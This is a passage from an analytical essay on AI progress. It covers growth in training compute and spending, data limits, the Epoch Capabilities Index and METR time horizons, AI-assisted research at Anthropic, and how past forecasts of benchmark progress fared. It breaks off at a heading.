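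Sometimes even the number of chips is unknown. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI also looked for benchmark scores at least as high as those of models known to exceed that level. This comparison gets less reliable as methods improve, because a newer model can reach an old score with much less compute.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model that probably took less training compute than the one before it, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why with invented but plausible budgets. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget would give about the same performance. The saving is a rough estimate and differs between benchmarks.

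Other leading models also fell below the trend, as GPT-5 did. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, whereas fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. The fivefold trend therefore describes the largest models, which were often not the best ones.

Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match it in eight months, and further growth would then be as expensive as growth in pretraining.

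These figures also cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and found that most of the 2024 compute went to experiments. OpenAI could therefore have used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

### More money, cheaper chips and longer runs

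Epoch finds that the cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar must buy about 43 percent more operations than it did a year earlier (5/3.5 ≈ 1.43). This is close to a separate measurement of AI chips, whose performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in compute (log 3.5 / log 5), and cheaper computing accounts for the rest.

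The extra money bought more chips and more time on them. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the total growth in training compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, however, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On the current trend, leading developers will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else made up the difference, growth in training compute would slow from a factor of 5 a year to 5/1.4 ≈ 3.6.

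The time needed for a 100-fold increase depends heavily on the yearly growth factor *g*:

years = log 100 / log *g*

| Growth per year | What it corresponds to | Years to 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | The trend since 2020 | 2.9 |
| 3.6× | The same trend without longer runs | 3.6 |
| 2.5× | Growth in new AI chip capacity since 2024 | 5.0 |
| 1.5× | Constant spending on ever cheaper chips | 11 |

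The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that using 100 times as much training compute as Chinchilla did would reduce the loss by only 4.4 percent. At the top growth rate, compute would increase 100-fold about every three years. If developers' budgets stopped growing, the same increase would take more than a decade.

### Data centres, electricity and capital spending

Analysts measure the computing power of data centres in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. In August 2024 the largest AI site listed by Epoch AI had 80,000. By November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by xAI (now part of SpaceX), with 1.5 million. Epoch estimates that the largest site's computing power doubles every seven months. At that rate, the largest site would have about 6 million in January 2028. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then,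 so growth would be slower than the trend unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, power at the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now approach one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and all AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front. Building one takes about two years.

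Most of this money comes from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their investment at $97 billion in 2020, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and almost no growth from then until 2030.

A plateau at that level would remove most of the growth in compute that comes from spending. But analysts have recently been poor at forecasting spending even for the current year. The Next Web (2026) reports that their estimate of AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Their forecast of flat spending after 2027 may reflect little more than their reluctance to predict further growth from such a high level.

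### The stock of human text

Larger models also need more text, and Chinchilla's training text was already more than a million times as long as Penn Treebank's. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter allows a rough check of those dates. With N = D/20, the formula C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D², so a single pass over the whole stock would need

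0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)² = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This is 54 times the compute of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Developers would reach it around the start of 2028 if compute grows fivefold a year, and around 2035 if it grows 1.5-fold a year. Developers who train smaller models on 100 tokens per parameter would need only 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to use the same text, and would reach that around the start of 2027 at fivefold growth. The calculation assumes all the compute goes into pretraining, so the dates could be later.

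Developers can also train on the same text several times. AlexNet made 90 passes through its images, and OpenAI calculated that the 2014 translation network of Sutskever and colleagues made 7.5 passes through its text. Repetition lets a network learn more of what it missed, but it adds no new facts and risks the overfitting seen on Penn Treebank. Even if a second pass were as good as new text, it would postpone the shortage by only about ten months, because twice the text supports four times the compute at Chinchilla's ratio and compute is growing fivefold a year. Four equally good passes would postpone it by about 1.7 years.

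Another option is synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that with current methods, training on synthetic text alone often gives worse results than training on a mixture that includes human text. Synthetic text also complicates the compute estimates, because when a large model writes the training text for a small one, it is unclear whether the compute behind the large model should count towards the small one.

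Token counts don't measure which skills the text covers. Forethought gives the example of financial modelling, where a developer may have many finished spreadsheets but no record of how an expert built one step by step. Expert demonstrations and practice tasks can fill that gap, but more web pages would not. Practice tasks can also teach a model to outperform the people who designed them, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

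Forethought thinks that the limited supply of text already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good web text. Reinforcement learning made up for much of the shortfall. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the shift in spending from pretraining to reasoning training.

### Whether the growth can continue to 2030

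Epoch says in its overview that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". This is a very strong claim about cost. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If that grew 3.5-fold a year for five years, a single training run in mid-2030 would cost about $260 billion, more than a fifth of what analysts expect all the hyperscalers together to invest that year.

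Recent borrowing is the best evidence that funding for AI computing power will not run out soon. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion construction plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed $34.5 billion of debt for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

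Most of the lenders relied partly on Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. The largest part of the supported chip debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. The case shows that a young company can raise very large sums when richer suppliers share the risk. Raising much more would depend on how much more risk those suppliers can take.

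Even some of the richer companies are running short of spare cash. Epoch estimates that in mid-2026 hyperscalers' investment was growing about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23 percent. On those trends, investment would overtake cash from operations around the third quarter. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Companies can keep increasing investment once it exceeds their cash from operations, but they have to rely more on reserves, loans and new shares.

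The supply of chips may set a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could both grow faster than the total because they used only 15 to 20 percent of it. If they start with 20 percent and keep those rates, their share reaches 80 percent when

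0.20 × (4/3)^t = 0.80

which gives t = 4.8 years, or late 2030. Newer figures bring that date forward. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. With 2.6 in place of 3, the two companies reach 80 percent after 3.2 years, in early 2029.

Once the largest training runs use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. If chips improve by 49 percent per dollar each year, fourfold annual growth would require total investment to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to reach about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7 percent of today's world economic output. Epoch concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI greatly accelerates the economy.

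Growth already shows some signs of slowing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow to 2.5-fold a year.

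Demand has not weakened, however. Epoch's latest estimates show Anthropic's spending on computing growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Growth at the fivefold rate therefore looks plausible for another year or two but unlikely to last the rest of the decade. Even if investment stopped rising, companies would keep adding chips, so total computing power would continue to grow for years.

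## Combined measures of ability and the speed-up of 2024

Forecasters cannot use growth in computing power to tell how fast ability is growing, and most single tests do not last long enough to show a trend. Two newer measures each combine many tests into one long series. Both have risen faster since 2024, around the time developers began to train reasoning models. In November 2026, an outside review reported a further speed-up inside Anthropic and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

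### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which assumes that every model has an ability C and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is steep, scores rise from near 0 to near 100 percent over a small range of ability.

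Two models that took different tests can be compared if a third model took both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 50 percent, so its ability is 0. Model Y scores 88 percent on the easy test, which gives it an ability of 2. Y also scores 27 percent on the hard test, so that test has a difficulty of 3. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, which gives it an ability of 4. Z is therefore 4 units above X.

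The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The software estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared errors. Many solutions fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if every ability and difficulty is doubled and every slope halved, or if the same amount is added to every ability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 300 would not mean twice the ability of 150.

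A single number also hides differences in what models do well. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models tended to do better. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, as can happen with the newest benchmarks, the scores contain little information about how hard the test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

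### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. Its original study combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, one set has 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. RE-Bench, at the other end of the range, is a set of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

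METR runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = σ(β × log₂(h / t))

The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on that model's curve. Its 50 percent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. These values determine β:

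log₂(289 minutes / 27 minutes) = 3.42  
β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

On this curve, Opus 4.5 would succeed at about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 43 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 99 percent horizon would be about seven seconds. That last figure extrapolates the curve much too far to be a real estimate, but it shows that a model with a long 50 percent horizon is not necessarily reliable on short tasks.

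The horizon measures how long a task takes a human, though it is often mistaken for the time a model can work without help. A model may finish a five-hour task in minutes or fail it at once. Success means passing the task's scoring rule, which may be less strict than an employer. METR's *Notes* describes a related check on SWE-bench Verified, in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests.

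### The two series and METR's ceiling

The ECI values in the table up to 2025 come from Epoch AI. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from Epoch's September 2026 page on that model, and Epoch's editions of the index differ slightly. METR measured the first three horizons with its original tasks and the others with Time Horizon 1.1, a revised set from January 2026. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which predate the correction, may be somewhat too high.

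| Model | Date | ECI | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | – | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | – | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | – |
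| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The time-horizon series effectively stops in spring 2026. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. Suppose a model has the same β as Opus 4.5, and the longest tasks take eight hours. If there are ten such tasks, the model's estimated horizon is 16 hours if it succeeds at six of them and 34 hours if it succeeds at seven.

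This problem affected METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, which METR described as not robust. METR needs longer tasks to measure whether growth has continued, and these are expensive to build because skilled people must spend days on each one.

The ECI can continue for longer because Epoch keeps adding harder benchmarks, but its estimates are uncertain, especially for older models. Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, compared with 139.9 to 143.8 for o1.

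### How reasoning models are trained

The largest change in training methods in the period these series cover was the move to reasoning models. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Developers train such models by giving a pretrained model problems whose answers software can check, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known result or writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

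The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its working before it answers. Software checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In one common version of the method, each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

advantage = reward − average reward of all attempts at the problem

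If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The training software adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

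Habits such as breaking a problem into parts, checking a result and trying another approach become more common even if the developer never demonstrates them, because attempts that include them are more likely to end in a right answer. The model's written reasoning also tends to get longer. A Transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens lets it do more computation on a hard problem, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

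InstructGPT's rewards came from a network that only approximated human judgement. It is harder for a model to game a reward for getting sums right, but many kinds of work, such as writing a persuasive report or managing a project, have no answer that software can easily check.

### More computation at use

A trained model can also do better if it uses more computation on each question. It can write out more steps, or make several attempts and give the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt has a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority answer is right 68 percent of the time with 5 attempts, 85 percent with 25 and 98 percent with 101. Real attempts by one model share many mistakes, so the gains are usually smaller. If the model is wrong more often than right, voting makes a wrong answer more likely.

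The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that charts of these gains can mislead. They usually plot computation on a logarithmic axis, so a straight line means that steady gains from working longer require exponentially more tokens. If every 10 points takes ten times the tokens, a model that scores 50 percent at 1 cent per question would cost $10 per question at 80 percent.

Ord's point applies to a single model. Newer models can reach higher scores at a lower cost, as they did on ARC-AGI-2, so training and cheaper computing can offset the rising cost. But a forecaster should not assume that a high score that took very long working is available at the old price.

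A similar limit applies to reasoning training. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, argues that progress will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. After that, developers can increase reinforcement learning compute only about as fast as their total compute.

### Testing for a break in 2024

Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

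The earlier ECI rate is less certain than the later one. From GLaM, a Google model of December 2021, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose 7.9 points a year. Measured instead from GPT-3.5, three months after GLaM, it rose 4.2 points a year. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, it rose 16.6 points a year. Growth was clearly faster after April 2024, but estimates of how much faster depend on a few early models.

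The April date also comes five months before o1-preview. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, scored 132.3 in May 2024, against 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo in April. The interval for Gemini 1.5 Pro extends down to 125.2, so this jump may be partly noise. But if the April date is right, reasoning models cannot have started the speed-up, even if they caused most of what followed.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied a more demanding test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, which tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that could get steadily steeper, including a hyperbola that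 reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. They fitted the curve to the early data, measured its errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. Frequent releases can look like faster progress even when ability improves at the same rate, so they also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held for all four.

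Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and WeirdML showed none. Across those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the data cannot show whether progress moved to a faster constant rate or is still speeding up. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

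WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so a real speed-up could be hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up focus on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. METR's *Featured Research* describes a study of nine benchmarks in areas including scientific reasoning, robotics and self-driving, which found growth generally similar to a doubling every seven months. This suggests that long-run growth extends beyond software. But seven months is the rate from before the speed-up, so the study does not show that the speed-up of 2024 extended as widely.

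### How much the chosen trend matters

Forecasters have to choose how far back to look when they extend a trend. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It noted that growth might have been faster in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and gave shorter doubling times for recent years.

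With a doubling time of d days, growth over two years is a factor of 2^(730/d). The last column of the table is based on a starting horizon of 12 hours and 40-hour working weeks.

| Data used | Doubling time in days | Growth over two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 13-fold | 4 weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 48-fold | 14 weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 | about 290-fold | 88 weeks |

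All three rates come from the same METR estimates. A system that can do four weeks of skilled work with a 50% success rate would be very different from one that can do more than a year and a half of it at the same rate, so the choice of period matters more than most refinements of the method.

The shortest period is the most relevant if the change in 2024 was permanent, but it is also the easiest to distort. Epoch found both a sudden jump and a steeper trend when reasoning models arrived, and a single line fitted to the data counts the jump as part of the trend. For example, a score that rises 10 points a year for two years and also jumps 6 points once grows by an average of 13 points a year, but it would grow by only 10 points a year afterwards unless it jumped again.

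### Whether the scales have a meaningful unit

One objection to all these calculations is that the scales have no natural unit. A rise from 140 to 150 on the ECI may not be the same improvement as a rise from 120 to 130. If points become easier to gain higher up the scale, an apparent speed-up could come from the scale alone. Time horizons have a familiar unit, but going from one minute to two may not be as hard as going from one week to two.

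*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers two ways to interpret the ECI. One is to compare a gain with the difference between two familiar models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other is to convert ability into a time horizon. On the paper's original scale, the fitted relationship is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and it explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4's ability of 1.60 converts to 3.8 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 4 minutes. One unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points, so growth of 8 points a year corresponds to a 3.5-fold longer horizon each year, and 15 points a year to a tenfold longer one. The first rate is close to METR's original 3.3-fold growth.

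This agreement is reassuring, but the two measures are not fully independent, since the conversion was fitted to METR's own estimates and both include many programming tasks. A better reply to the objection is that changing the unit multiplies the growth rates before and after April 2024 by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Only a scale that stretches unevenly could create the speed-up, and it would have to do so at about the same time in two measures built in different ways. The uneven stretching would also have to be the reason reasoning models improved faster than other models tested on the same scale.

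The objection is more damaging to long forecasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its trend to an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks. Nobody has tested the conversion anywhere near that level.

### AI's part in speeding up research

AI systems that help develop their successors could speed up progress further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

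METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The gain in research is smaller than the gain in code because research also depends on other work. For example, if research output equals code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3), a standard kind of formula in economics, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work doubles the output. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if each researcher's output did double, the pace of progress might not, because experiments also need computing power.

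Staff surveys are also weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted earlier evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and published its conclusions on 5 November. It saw scores for unreleased models, training compute figures and data on research methods, and interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or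 3 times would not have surprised it.

Unreleased models affect the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. The company's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on Anthropic's August risk report, says the company had found that growth was accelerating but was not yet twice as fast as before AI assistance.

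METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the pace doubled, that estimate implies that progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Most of the help came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and METR heard that fully autonomous contributions still mattered less. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because they came from quick, informal polls.

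Outsiders cannot check the argument properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR's team disagreed about how to interpret it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the deletions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

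METR also says its estimate could be too high, because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and because the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Epoch's public data partly support the second reason. Claude 3 Opus had the best ECI score in February 2024, at 126.6. From there, Anthropic's best score rose 12.5 points a year to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, while the best score from any developer rose 14.8 points a year to GPT-5 Pro in October. Catching up with that pace would explain a speed-up of about 1.2 times, much less than METR found. METR may also have underestimated the change, since further automation of research could increase the pace again. It saw no major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that assessment.

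The public series does not show a second doubling in the rate of progress. If the best ECI score had kept rising at 15 points a year after Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it would have reached about 166 by early September 2026, or about 178 at 30 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. In simulated data, the ECI method could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months, so a sudden doubling across the public frontier would probably have been visible by then.

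AI assistance has therefore probably sped up progress within Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but it had not visibly changed the public trend by September 2026. Both can be true because the public index excludes Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic is only one developer. Independent scores for those models, once they are public, would be a better test than more surveys of the people who built them.

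## How forecasts of language-model progress turned out

Extending the trend from 2019, 2023 or 2024 gives very different forecasts, and in 2026 no one can yet tell which starting year is right. Older forecasts can be checked because their deadlines have passed. Since 2016, contests, surveys and published scenarios have produced enough dated predictions to compare experts, professional forecasters and simple extrapolation, mostly over one to three years.

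Many of these forecasts are ranges. If a forecaster gives each range a 90 percent chance of containing the result, about one result in ten should fall outside, so a single score of 75 against a range of 50 to 70 does not show that the forecaster's ranges are too narrow. If four or five results in ten fall outside, they are.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores any model would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The others tested video recognition and how well image programs handle pictures altered to fool them.

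| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. In a 2023 review of the contest on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote that the forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely.

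The size of the miss on MATH was partly luck. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, on the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high. The forecasters' mistake was that they assigned almost no probability to a jump, although jumps of this size had happened before. On LAMBADA, the collection of passages from novels, the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year of the test's release.

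Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. This limit cannot fully explain the forecasting errors, because Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, for a separate forecast without it. They gave only about a one in four chance that a model would pass 50 percent on MATH by 2026.

Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contest's forecasters. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes his second attempt, a one-hour exercise with his research group in July 2022. A year later the best scores were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. He had put the chance of a lower score at 41 percent for MATH and 66 percent for MMLU, so both results were near the middle of his ranges. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was slightly better than his, while Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

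His reasons were less accurate than his numbers. He listed likely sources of improvement, such as better prompts and more mathematical training data, but forgot that newer models would also train on more text in general. Two good forecasts made just after a large surprise are encouraging but too few to establish skill.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI or climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of the results were for tests of AI, including QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long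 passages. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Better language models raised all four scores together, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

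The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. For the same year, the superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and the experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million.

Across all the short-run questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extension. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The result is a good reason to start from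 the trend, but it is little help in deciding how to extend a score that has stayed at 7 percent.

People's short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, so forecasting the MATH score well did not by itself make someone's views on the distant future more credible.

### Sceptical predictions that failed

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) reported that "accuracy is increasing very slowly with model size" and concluded that, if the trend continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. About 15 months later, Minerva raised the best score above 50 percent by combining a large model with extra mathematical text, written working and a vote among many answers. The paper's conditional claim therefore held up better than the impression it gave of slow progress.

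In a 2023 interview that Planned Obsolescence quotes, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once expected anything "even remotely like a human mind" to be centuries away. His remark is good evidence that an informed sceptic was surprised, but nobody can score it as a forecast, because he was recalling an earlier belief that had no deadline and people still disagree about whether current models resemble a human mind.

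Forecasts of spending are easier to check. Both groups in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 had already cost about $500 million by 2025. Cotra criticised the tournament's figure in 2023 and predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, about twice the Grok 4 estimate.

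AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022 when AI would gain particular abilities. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 respondents were fairly well calibrated, though they underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in game-playing and robotics. The 2022 respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or beating an expert at answering factual questions that a web search can settle, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

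### Forecasts for 2025

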